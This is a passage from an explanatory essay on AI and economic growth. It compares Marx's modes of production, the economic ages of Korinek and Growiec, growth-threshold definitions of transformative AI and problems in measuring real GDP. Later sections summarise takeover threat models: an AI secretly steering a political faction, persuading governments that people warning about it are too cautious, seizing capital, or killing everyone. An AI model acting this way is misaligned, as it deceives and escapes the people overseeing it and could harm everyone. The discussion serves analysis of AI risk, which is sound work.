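The phrase "mode of production" is best known from Karl Marx, whose *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859) distinguishes productive forces from relations of production. Productive forces are what people produce with, such as land, tools, skills and labour. Relations of production are the arrangements under which people use them, including who owns the land and tools and who works for whom. A medieval lord and a modern farming company might grow the same wheat on the same field, but the lord's serfs owe him labour, while the company hires workers for wages.

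Marx lists four successive modes: Asiatic, ancient, feudal and modern bourgeois (capitalist). The first three were mainly farming societies, so they all fall within Hanson's single farming mode. Because Hanson identifies modes by their growth rates, one fit included a mode that matched no known way of producing, which could not happen under Marx's definition.

In Marx's account of how one mode of production replaces another, productive forces develop until the existing property relations hold them back. An era of social revolution follows and ends with new property relations, which appear only after the conditions for them have matured inside the old society. This resembles Hanson's fast sector growing inside a slow economy, but Hanson's transition ends with a higher growth rate, and growth rates play no part in Marx's account. For Marx, new machines alone would not make a new mode of production.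 He wrote that "Political economy, however, is not technology" in a text that the Marxists Internet Archive titles *Marx rejects the Robinson Crusoe foundation of Adam Smith*.

### Land, labour and machines that replace labour

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) defines an economic age by its limiting input, the one that holds output back because it can't expand along with the others. The third age begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. Korinek assumes that robots able to do any physical work will follow soon afterwards.

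| Age | Output | Inputs that can expand | Limiting input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | A × F(T, L) | Labour (L) | Land (T) |
| Industrial | A × F(K, L) | Capital (K) | Labour (L) |
| AGI | A × F(K, L + M) | Capital (K) and machine workers (M) | None in the formula |

A is again the level of technology, and F is whatever rule turns the inputs into output. In the Malthusian age, people could add labour by having children, but they couldn't add land, so land was the most valuable input.

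In the industrial age, capital replaced land in the formula. People can accumulate capital by investing output, but the number of workers grows slowly, so labour became the limiting input. Wages in advanced countries rose to about twenty times subsistence.

The plus sign in the last row means a machine can do anything a worker can. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and acquires machines that do the work of another 900. People then supply a tenth of all labour, and employers have no reason to pay a person more than an equivalent machine costs. Because investment can increase both capital and the number of machine workers, human population growth no longer limits the growth of output. Korinek (2024) concludes in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that this would end the industrial age, much as industrialization ended the Malthusian age.

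The formula leaves out some inputs that would remain scarce. Korinek distinguishes inputs that are temporarily expensive from those whose supply cannot be increased. A leading Nvidia AI chip cost about $60,000 in 2024, but Korinek is certain that the same computing power will be much cheaper within a few years. The supply of land is fixed, and raw materials and energy are also limited, so housing, energy and food could become more expensive relative to computers, robots and human labour.

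### What becomes scarce after human thought

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, divides inputs into those that supply physical action and those that supply information. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, start from the observation that producing anything takes a physical action and instructions for it. They call whatever performs the action hardware, which includes human muscles as well as machines. Software is whatever supplies the instructions, including human thought as well as computer code. In symbols,

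output = F(L + K, H + Ψ),

where L is now human physical labour only, K is physical capital (including computers and robots), H is human cognitive work and Ψ is digital software.

The inputs inside each sum can replace each other. For example, an excavator can do the work of people with shovels. But the excavator still needs a driver or a program, because hardware and software can't replace each other. Whichever of the two is scarcer therefore limits output.

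Farming societies were short of hardware, since they had little besides land and muscle. Industry replaced muscle with machines, which Growiec and colleagues call mechanisation. As machines multiplied, human thought became scarce, which raised wages and the rewards of education. Since about 1980, computers have begun to replace human thought too, and Growiec and colleagues use the term automation only for this second process.

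They estimated all four inputs for the United States from 1968 to 2019. The last column comes from *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth* (Growiec, 2025).

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Share of GDP growth it accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human physical labour | 0.8% | 87 years | 6% |
| Physical capital | 2.8% | 25 years | 24% |
| Human cognitive work | 2.8% | 25 years | 42% |
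| Digital software | 4.8% | 15 years | 28% |

These figures are rough because Growiec and colleagues assume, rather than measure, the 1.5% a year that technology adds to both cognitive work and digital software. They also judge how manual each occupation is at a single date, so they miss any change within occupations.

Growiec and colleagues expect computing hardware to be the next scarce input. Once AI can do every cognitive task, its owners can copy it at almost no cost until it fills all the available computers. After that, output can grow only as fast as people or machines build more hardware. They suggest that output might then double every two to three years, as computing power does now. In a still later era, technologies such as fusion power or quantum computing might remove that limit too.

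Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, work out who would earn the income. AI software's share may rise sharply at first, but it then falls towards zero because copies are so plentiful, while the share going to physical capital, such as computers and robots, rises towards 100%. If some essential tasks still need people, however, human work remains scarce and labour keeps a stable share of income in the long run.

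Korinek and Growiec both describe the limit on growth shifting from the number of people, which investment can't expand, to something investment can expand. Korinek treats AGI as the start of a new age, whereas Growiec and colleagues regard AI as the second wave of a Digital Revolution that has already begun. They compare it to the arrival of electricity and the internal combustion engine in the industrial era.

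### The argument from past modes to AI

The case for expecting faster growth from AI, by analogy with earlier modes, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past modes of production changed the limiting input.
2. Each such change raised the growth rate.
3. AI would change the limiting input again.
4. Growth would therefore rise again.

**Past modes changed the limiting input.** Korinek describes only one completed change, from land to labour. Farming may have raised the limit set by land without replacing it, since foragers also depended on what the land around them could provide. One reply is that if land was still plentiful when people first planted crops, it became the limiting input only after farmers had filled it. But Growiec's sequence doesn't match limits to modes one for one either. In it, the scarce input is machines in early industry and human thought in mature industry, so the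 limit changed within a single mode.

Industrialisation raised the growth rate, but the new limit, labour, may have been a result of faster growth rather than its cause. In Korinek's account, technology and capital expanded first, and labour became scarce because it couldn't keep up. It is doubtful that farming also raised the growth rate, since Zahid and colleagues found the same rate among farmers and foragers.

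Growiec (2022), in *Accelerating Growth in the Past*, counts five revolutions (cognitive, agricultural, scientific, industrial and digital) and finds that growth accelerated by orders of magnitude after each. But the measure of development, such as population, scientific knowledge, GDP or useful data, changes from era to era. The volume of data now doubles every two to three years, while world GDP takes 20 to 30. The Digital Revolution therefore counts as an acceleration in data but not, so far, in GDP. *The Digital Era, Viewed From a Perspective of Millennia of Economic Growth* holds that each era redefines both the inputs and the output of production. If so, doubling times for output are hard to compare across eras.

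The best reply relies on theory instead of history. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that if machines can do people's work, growth rises under almost any standard assumptions, because an economy can then invest its output in more workers. This argument would hold even if farming had never raised growth, so the historical pattern is much less important to the case for AI.

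**AI would change the limiting input again.** So far, digital software has made human thought more valuable. Growiec puts the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.36 for 1968 to 2019. This is well below 1, so a shortage of human thought limits what additional software can achieve. Growiec chose the number to match American growth, wages and labour's share of income, and the period predates modern language models. If future AI still needs people for some essential tasks, human thought will remain the limiting input.

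Trammell and Korinek argue that rising wages will eventually make full automation profitable, provided that machines able to do all work are possible at some cost. Suppose such a machine costs $1 million a year to run and a worker costs $50,000, so nobody would buy the machine today. If wages rise 2% a year and the machine's cost stays the same, wages will reach $1 million in about 150 years. If the machine costs $10 million a year, wages will take about 270 years to match it. The argument is a reason to expect full automation eventually, but it implies an early date only if the machines become cheap quickly.

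Law and preference could also preserve a role for people. Korinek notes that judges and company officers must currently be human, and that parents may want people to look after their children even if machines do it equally well. He expects many of these barriers to weaken over time.

**Growth would therefore rise again.** Even if all three premises are true, the next limiting input might be one that nobody can expand, such as land or minerals. If production needs that input and nothing can replace it, growth will eventually stop however many machine workers there are. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income and people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. They calculate that if land's share were 5% and technology kept improving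 at the same pace, full automation would still raise long-run growth more than tenfold.

### When new techniques and fast growth come apart

| Case | New way of producing? | New limiting input? | Lasting rise in growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early farming | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Industrialisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity and computers | New techniques | No | No |
| China after 1978 | New to China only | No | No |
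| Guyana after 2019 | No | No | Unlikely |

Farming is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a new mode of production is more productive. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated calories produced per hour of work from archaeological evidence and records of foragers and of farmers who used hand tools on plentiful land. Foragers produced about 50% more per hour, according to the Santa Fe Institute (2011). Bowles thinks farming succeeded more because of its social, military and demographic advantages than because of its productivity.

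Total output could rise even though everyone worked longer for their food, because a field feeds more people than the same area of wild land. Like the population booms that followed the first farmers in Europe, this gain need not raise the growth rate permanently.

Farming also depended on a change in property. Foraging groups commonly let any member use the group's territory, so someone who sowed a field could not count on keeping the harvest. Early farming therefore qualifies as a new mode much more clearly under Marx's definition than it does by growth rates.

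China shows how fast an economy can grow by adopting methods that already exist. After the reforms of 1978, its output grew by nearly 10% a year for about three decades, doubling about every seven years, before growth slowed. Farm workers moved into factories that used machinery and methods from richer countries. Control of production also changed greatly, as China replaced collective farms with household farming and allowed private firms. By Marx's standard this might count as a new mode of production for China, but private firms and wage labour were already common elsewhere.

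Guyana began producing offshore oil at the end of 2019, and its economy grew by more than 30% in four of the next five years. At 40% a year, output doubles in about two years. Most of the increase came from platforms that foreign companies ran with established techniques, while most Guyanese worked much as before. Growth at this pace can continue only while the companies keep adding production.

Measuring world output instead of a single country's removes most of this problem, because Guyana is too small to affect the total. But China is large enough that its growth can shorten the world's doubling time without any new mode of production, so faster world growth doesn't prove that one has emerged.

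Electricity and computers changed techniques throughout the economy, but neither permanently raised growth in the richest countries. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) presents an explanation by the economist Robert Gordon, who counts three industrial revolutions: steam and railways, then electricity, then computers and the internet. Gordon attributes much of the fast growth between the 1950s and 1970s to technologies from the second and third together. After 1972 the effects of the second wore off, and computers alone did less for productivity.

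Korinek's account can explain why growth did not stay higher. Electric motors and computers made workers more productive, but firms still needed workers to use them, so labour remained the limiting input. This explanation risks becoming circular, because anyone could say of any disappointing technology that it left the limiting input unchanged. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has a similar problem. It reserves the term "production revolution" for farming and industry because they are the most extreme cases, but if only large effects qualify, production revolutions have large effects by definition.

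Shares of income offer a more independent test. In these theories, income flows to the scarce input, so a new limiting input should change how income is divided. Land was the most valuable input in the Malthusian age, and natural resources now earn under 5% of income. Labour received about 61% of American income on average between 1968 and 2019. Its share has declined in many countries since the 1980s but is still far from zero, which suggests that computers had not replaced labour as the limiting input by 2019. If AI replaces labour in that role, labour's share should fall a long way.

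### Ownership and control

The doubling time of world output doesn't measure who owns or receives that output. Marx's definition therefore classifies some changes differently from a growth threshold. If AI remains a tool and firms go on hiring people for wages, the relations of production are much the same even if growth doubles. Under capitalism, most people live by selling their labour to those who own the means of production. If machines did all the work, wage labour would disappear, which could create a new mode of production even if the same people owned the machines and output grew no faster.

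Ownership can also affect the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on income from capital currently save more than people who live on wages, so a shift of income towards owners could increase investment. Korinek points out that patents and copyrights reward inventors but also restrict ideas that everyone could otherwise use. Marx's claim that property relations can hold back productive forces is therefore compatible with modern growth theory, though the theory doesn't imply that a revolution must follow.

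Ownership has its largest effect on who benefits. In the United States, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. Each worker has only one brain, but capital can be inherited and can accumulate without limit. If nearly all income came from capital, income would come to be distributed about as unequally as ownership.

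Growiec and colleagues describe very different societies that could use the same technology. A few people might own nearly all the capital, or everyone might hold an equal share. In another scenario, AI systems own a growing part of the economy and trade alongside people, who keep their own property. Suppose output starts at 100, all of it human income, and doubles four times to 1,600, and AI systems receive the entire increase. Human income is still 100, but its share of output has fallen to about 6%. If the AI systems then seized all physical capital, human income could fall to zero without lengthening the doubling time.

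## Defining transformative AI by the speed of growth

Marx's definition of a mode of production does not include growth, but several researchers who forecast advanced AI now define transformative AI by how fast the world economy would grow. The term originally had no numerical threshold. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for future AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy at the time and wanted a name for the kind of AI its grants should address.

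Karnofsky also gave a more detailed version, which Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, a reference page, reproduces. AI qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
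- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

None of these conditions requires economic growth. An AI able to do most jobs would qualify before any firm had used it, and a surveillance system could qualify without raising output.

### Like electricity or like the Industrial Revolution

Luke Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who come across this definition take it to mean something much smaller. He thinks this may be partly due to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which puts AI in a series with steam, electricity and computers and so suggests a change about as large as those brought by electricity and computers. To show the difference, he charted six measures of human empowerment and wellbeing over recorded history. In his charts, the change that followed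 the first Industrial Revolution was much larger than any other, including those associated with the Black Death, the two world wars, and the second and third industrial revolutions.

Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone divide these changes into three levels in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. At every level, AI causes practically irreversible changes. The levels differ in how many parts of life change and how extreme the change is.

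| Level | What changes | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important parts of life, with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The same, but extreme enough to radically change measures of human progress and wellbeing | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

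Karnofsky's transformative AI corresponds to the bottom row, not the middle one. "Transformative AI" can therefore mean AI with an impact like that of electricity in one text and like that of the Industrial Revolution in another.

The two comparisons imply very different growth rates. Electrification is irreversible, since hospitals and trade now depend on it, but the American productivity boom that Philippon links partly to electricity had faded by 2019. AI with an effect as large as electricity's could change most people's work and still leave the world economy doubling every 20 to 30 years.

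Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that no technology is known to have caused change on the largest scale by itself. The Industrial Revolution came from a cluster of inventions. They think AI could be different because it is more a method for producing technologies than a single technology.

### Putting a number on the comparison

Ajeya Cotra, who forecast the arrival of transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, put numbers on the vague phrase "comparable to the Industrial Revolution." World output grew about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Another tenfold acceleration, from today's 2% to 3%, would bring growth to 20% to 30% a year. Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would cause this acceleration if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*,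 says this seems to be the standard definition.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, uses the term "explosive growth" for growth in gross world product above 30% a year. Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal list this threshold among the possible signs of transformative AI. Paul Christiano distinguishes a gradual transition from a sudden one by using two doubling times instead of one growth rate.

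| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent world growth | about 3% | 23 years | – |
| Cotra | 20% to 30% | 3.8 to 2.6 years | Software could cause this growth if used wherever profitable |
| Davidson | above 30% | under 2.6 years | World output actually grows this fast |
| Christiano, gradual phase | 18.9% on average | 4 years | Output doubles over four years, before it first doubles in one |
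| Christiano, sudden phase | 100% | 1 year | Output doubles within a single year |

Kokotajlo calculates that growth on Roodman's hyperbolic curve, which has a median explosion date of 2047, would become fast enough to count as transformative in about 2037. The formula for hyperbolic growth gives the same answer. Ten years before the explosion date, the growth rate is 1 / (0.55 × 10), or 18%, which compounds to 20% over a year.

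Cotra's factor of ten depends on which dates one compares. Growth kept rising after 1850, and the increase from 0.1% to today's 3% is thirtyfold. Another thirtyfold increase would put the threshold at 90% growth a year, a doubling time of 13 months. Maddison's estimate for 1500 to 1820 is 0.32%, and from that starting point growth had only tripled by the middle of the nineteenth century. Another tripling, from today's 3%, would put the threshold at about 9% a year.

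Cotra's definition assumes that software is used wherever it would be profitable. Software that regulators kept out of hospitals, schools and factories could therefore meet the definition while world output went on growing 3% a year and the statistics showed no change. Davidson's definition depends on how fast the economy actually grows. Cotra's definition also requires showing that software caused the acceleration, and economic historians still disagree about what caused the last one.

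A threshold for actual growth also needs a rule for recoveries. If a disaster halved world output and the economy regained its old level in two years, it would have grown 41% a year without any new technology. Counting only growth above the previous peak avoids this problem.

### Christiano's takeoff test

Writers on AI risk use "takeoff" for the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. He expects the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

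To see which cases the test distinguishes, suppose people produce 100 units of output in year 0 and their output grows 3% a year. AI can do the same work, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table compares AI output that triples every year with AI output that starts far smaller but grows tenfold every year.

| Year | AI output, tripling | Total | Growth | AI output, tenfold | Total | Growth |
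|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 101 | – | 0.0014 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% | 0.014 | 103 | 3% |
| 2 | 12.6 | 119 | 11% | 0.14 | 106 | 3% |
| 3 | 37.8 | 147 | 24% | 1.4 | 111 | 4% |
| 4 | 113 | 226 | 54% | 14 | 127 | 14% |
| 5 | 340 | 456 | 102% | 140 | 256 | 102% |

On both paths, output doubles between years 4 and 5. Takeoff is slow on the tripling path because output had already more than doubled over the previous four years, from 101 to 226, and fast on the tenfold path because it had risen only 27%. If human output grows 3% a year, takeoff is fast when AI output grows more than about 3.2-fold a year.

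*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses the tripling case to show why the name "slow" in Christiano's test often misleads people. Growth on that path climbs from 6% to 102% in four years. In a slow takeoff, AI also has large economic effects earlier, relative to the arrival of the most powerful systems.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checked whether the world economy had ever failed a scaled version of the test, by doubling in n years without first doubling in 4n years. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC without having doubled in any earlier period of four thousand years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, most likely without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. Both cases depend on the oldest and least reliable figures in De Long's series. Since year 1, every doubling in that series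 has taken at least a third as long as the one before it, so even the Industrial Revolution counts as slow, and a fast takeoff would have no precedent in the more reliable part of the record.

The test can also miss growth that most people would consider transformative. If output grew at a steady 15% a year, it would double every five years, so neither of Christiano's doublings would ever happen, but the economy would be eight times as large after 15 years.

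### What a growth threshold gains

Forecasters who define transformative AI by a growth threshold don't have to agree on what intelligence is. People who disagree about whether a machine really understands anything can still agree on whether world output grew 30% last year, and they can compare that rate with two centuries of reasonably good estimates.

Definitions that count tasks are harder to apply, because the tasks people do change as machines take over the old ones. Korinek, Brynjolfsson and Agrawal discuss a standard proposed by the investor Vinod Khosla: AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Machines have probably already automated more than 80% of what workers did in 1800, so if Khosla's standard were applied to the jobs of 1800, the transformation would already be over.

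The main drawback of waiting for growth is delay. In a footnote to Muehlhauser's explanation, Open Philanthropy suggests that by 1810 the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been almost guaranteed, although most had not yet happened. In De Long's series, the doubling then under way took 90 years. Anyone who waited for growth of 1% a year would have recognised the Industrial Revolution decades late. Open Philanthropy therefore forecasts when developments in AI will "lock in" the transition, which may be well before the growth occurs.

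### AI that takes control before output rises

A delay of decades could matter a great deal to someone trying to prevent a disaster, even if it matters little to an economic historian. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argues that anyone trying to reduce the risk from AI should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to do so. That point could come years before growth speeds up.

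Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of more capable AI, but they may require different abilities, and each would follow those abilities after its own delay. Unless someone shows that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar, there is little reason to expect the two to happen at about the same time.

Kokotajlo then gives reasons why control could change hands first. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single system that secretly directs a political faction might be worth a million dollars a day. New products and factories take years to build, while Hernán Cortés needed only two years to conquer Mexico. An AI with harmful aims might not need to seize power openly if it could persuade governments that the few people warning about it are too cautious. Rival states might keep their best AI secret, so it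 could change the balance of power without reaching the market.

He uses two scenarios to show how far the economic measures can diverge from the danger. In the first, a government builds a human-level AI so large that an hour of its thinking costs $10,000. The AI quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy, so output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one. By Christiano's test this is a slow takeoff, though people had little time to react. In the second, many companies develop AI over several years and everyone can see the danger coming, but the new technology takes so long to spread that growth eventually leaps from 3% to 300%. The test would call this fast, even though people had plenty of warning.

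Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, dominated the oceans, and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Much of the world could no longer avoid European domination, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. On Garfinkel's reading, however, growth had already begun to rise after 1500, which weakens the precedent because the conquests came before most of the acceleration but not all of it.

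Kokotajlo accepts that the analogy is loose and that a point of no return could also come during or after the acceleration. The argument implies that slow growth is a poor reason to feel safe, but not that a takeover is likely.

Yudkowsky took a more extreme position in a 2021 discussion of Christiano's test. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds, so it would never reach 3,000%. In his view, regulation and slow adoption will keep early AI from changing the economy much. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes most of the time. He also thought an AI capable of getting around such barriers would not need to sell anything before killing everyone.

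Christiano expects more economic warning. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which should have almost as large an effect. He therefore expects annual growth to reach perhaps 50% some years before it reaches 100%. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the chimpanzee, whose brain resembles a human's but which has far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI developers will work on usefulness directly and so should improve it more gradually.

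If Yudkowsky is right, AI could cause human extinction without meeting Davidson's threshold. Karnofsky's original wording fits this case better, since extinction would be a transition as significant as the Industrial Revolution.

### Scientific progress without much growth

Economic output could also lag behind scientific progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) measure the possible effects of AI by technological progress rather than output. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The first atomic bomb test would then come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours.

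If output kept pace with this progress, it would rise 19-fold in ten years, as much as in a century of 3% growth. That is growth of 34% a year, slightly above Davidson's threshold. But output might not keep pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Discoveries then have to become products that people make and buy.

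Even fast growth in a small part of the economy usually adds little to total growth. Suppose the goods that AI-driven science improves make up 3% of spending, and everything else grows 3% a year. If the quantity of those goods doubles in a year, total growth is only about 6%. For total growth to reach 30%, their quantity would have to rise tenfold in that year.

Science could thus change radically for years while world output still took more than ten years to double. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about people having to make irreversible decisions too fast, and a growth threshold could miss that problem.

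### Why a doubling may have no single meaning

Every numerical threshold treats real output, meaning output adjusted for inflation, as a single quantity. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that it isn't one. Nobody can add meals to computers directly, so statisticians average their growth rates, giving each good a weight equal to its share of spending:

growth of real output = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity) over all goods.

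If people spend a fifth of their money on food, producing 10% more food raises total output by 2%. These spending shares depend on prices, which change most when technology changes.

Suppose an economy produces 50 meals and 50 hours of computing, at $1 each. Fifteen years later, it produces 60 meals, still at $1 each, and 5,000 hours of computing at one cent each. How much has output grown?

| Prices used | Output before | Output after | Increase | Growth per year |
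|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | $100 | $5,060 | 51-fold | 30% |
| New prices | $50.50 | $110 | 2.2-fold | 5% |

This economy grows at about the rate Davidson calls explosive when measured with the old prices, but only about as fast as the world did in the 1950s and 1960s when measured with the new ones. Statistical offices usually avoid choosing between old and new prices by updating the weights every year and linking the results, a method called chaining. Here chaining would give roughly a tenfold increase, or 17% a year.

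Better data could fix some of the problems with real output. Nordhaus showed that conventional price indexes missed most of the fall in the price of light since 1800, because they tracked candles, fuel and lamps instead of the light itself. De Long's fourfold allowance for new goods is a rough attempt to correct for such omissions. The economist Philip Trammell notes that surveys could fill many of these gaps by asking how much money people would accept to give up a new product.

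Trammell's main objection would remain even with perfect data. The formula measures prosperity properly only if everyone has the same tastes and spends the same share of income on each good, however rich or poor they are. This is false, since a starving person spends a much larger share on food than a billionaire does. As a result, measured growth depends on the order in which things happen.

Trammell's example is an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow 5% a year, so output doubles every 14 years. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows 1% a year. People can only enjoy so much food, so they spend a growing share of their income on music. When quartets make up half of spending, growth is 3% and output takes 23 years to double. When they make up nearly all of it, growth is close to 1% and output takes about 70 years to double. Everyone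 has as much food as they would have had anyway, plus the music, but measured growth has fallen by four fifths.

If the quartets later disappear, measured output falls further. People then have the same food they would have had if nobody had ever invented the quartet, yet real output is lower than it would have been.

AI could have the same effect on a larger scale. Machines might make far more of every existing good while also inventing new ones that are harder to produce in quantity, and spending would move to the new ones. In one of Trammell's models, each good in turn becomes free and unlimited, as digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* have. But by then people have stopped spending money on it, so measured growth never accelerates. Trammell still expects full automation to raise measured growth greatly in most cases.

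In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Trammell even said that real GDP "is not a quantity". Two economies could be identical in 1950 and identical again in 2025, yet show different growth in between because one of them got the iPhone before the microwave. The interviewer, Anson Ho, replied that some quantities in physics also depend on the route taken, such as the work done in moving an object. His reply supports calling real GDP a quantity, but it doesn't justify comparing growth rates between economies that took different routes.

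Trammell's example of a horse economy shows how measuring growth in doublings can fail over very long periods. The Golden Horde, a Mongol empire, used horses for transport, milk and leather. Suppose its people consumed nothing else. If ten horses count as twice as much consumption as five, then a large enough herd must count as more than everything a middle-class American consumes today. But many people would refuse to exchange a modern life for any number of horses, so no number of doublings gets from the horse economy to modern consumption.

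A doubling in a Malthusian economy mostly added people, whereas recent doublings have come more from new and better goods. The 909-year doubling time of Hanson's farmers and the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019 therefore measure partly different things. If AI changed the mode of production during a doubling, whether output had doubled would depend on which prices were used to measure it.

### The case for keeping the measure

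Growth is still a useful measure when a boom is broad. Real output growth is a weighted average of the growth of individual goods, so it always lies between the slowest and the fastest. If the quantity of everything people buy, including new goods, grew at least 30% a year, output would too, whatever the weights. Prices matter so much in the example with meals and computing only because one good grew a hundredfold and the other by a fifth. If machines could do all physical and cognitive work, as in Korinek's third age, growth might be broad enough that the choice of prices would matter much less.

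Real output also works well for many comparisons. Trammell accepts that at any given time, people in countries with higher GDP per person are nearly always better off, and that within a country, years and decades with higher output tend to be better. The correlation becomes unreliable for comparisons between futures with different technologies.

The alternatives are better measures of particular things, but they don't give forecasters a single number to disagree about. Korinek, Brynjolfsson and Agrawal suggest following many indicators together, including computing power, energy use, wages, interest rates and labour's share of income, and they don't expect any one of them to have a sharp boundary that marks transformative AI. Trammell recommends energy consumption for measuring how fast people use up physical resources. For measuring how well off people are, he prefers a combination of interest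 rates and the value people put on reducing their risk of death.

Some critics reject GDP for a different reason. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that extra income does little for people's wellbeing once their needs are met, and that economic activity is closely tied to the use of energy and materials. This objection to making growth a goal has less force against using growth as a threshold for transformative AI, because a transition can be enormous without being good. The Industrial Revolution, for example, was enormous but was not good for many of the people who lived through its early decades.

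A growth threshold is more useful for showing that AI is transformative than for showing that it is not. If world output rose well above its previous peak and kept growing 30% a year, it would be hard to deny that something comparable to the Industrial Revolution was happening. But if growth were only 3% a year, AI might still have transformed science or put people's control of the future at risk. Trammell tentatively suggests that real GDP growth may also be a fair guide to how fast the world feels as if it is changing, if people pay attention to goods roughly in proportion to what they spend on them.

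## How AI could shorten the doubling time

At 30% a year, world output would double in 2.6 years, about ten times as fast as it does now. Hanson modelled AI-driven growth of this order in 2001, and *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) examines the arguments for and against it at length. The case for such growth relies on two feedback loops. In one, output pays for machines that do people's work, and these machines produce more output. In the other, output pays for research, which makes all the machines more productive. A few standard equations show how strong each loop has to be.

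### Why more machines are not enough today

Philippon's estimates of productivity used the standard formula for output,

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α),

where A is technology, K is capital, L is labour and α is roughly one third. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26% (2^(1/3) is 1.26), because the same workers now have twice as many machines to run.

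Suppose people save and invest 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. The capital stock then grows at a rate of

25% × (Y / K) − 5%.

If an economy starts with a third of a dollar of annual output per dollar of capital, its capital grows 3.3% a year at first. But with labour and technology fixed, each addition to capital raises output by less than the last, so output per dollar of capital (Y / K) falls. By the time capital has doubled, it is growing only 0.25% a year. It levels off at 2.15 times its original level, where output is just 29% higher and all investment goes into replacing worn-out equipment. Output can then keep growing only if the workforce grows or technology improves.

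### An economy that can build its own workers

The result changes if machines can do everything a worker does, as in Korinek's third age. Investment can then buy machine workers as well as ordinary equipment, and doubling both doubles output. People eventually supply such a small part of the labour that the formula can leave them out. If K now includes the machine workers,

Y = B × K,

where B is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. (This B has nothing to do with the exponent in Roodman's curve.) B doesn't fall as capital accumulates, so growth can continue indefinitely at a rate of

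saving rate × B − depreciation rate.

With 25% saving and 5% depreciation, the results are as follows.

| B | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 2/3 | 11.7% | 6.3 years |
| 1.4 | 30% | 2.6 years |

In the first row, machines do every job and the economy still takes 21 years to double. Because of automation, growth no longer depends on more people or new inventions, but it is no faster than it is now. Even if people invested everything they produced, the economy would grow 28% a year, just below Davidson's threshold. Explosive growth therefore requires capital that produces far more each year than it does today, a much higher saving rate, or both.

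Trammell and Korinek describe the equivalent of B in their model as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. They expect it to rise after full automation, because inventors would then gain most from improving machines. If B rose 2% a year from one third, growth would take about 72 years to reach 30%, compared with 15 years if B rose 10% a year.

### What a machine worker costs

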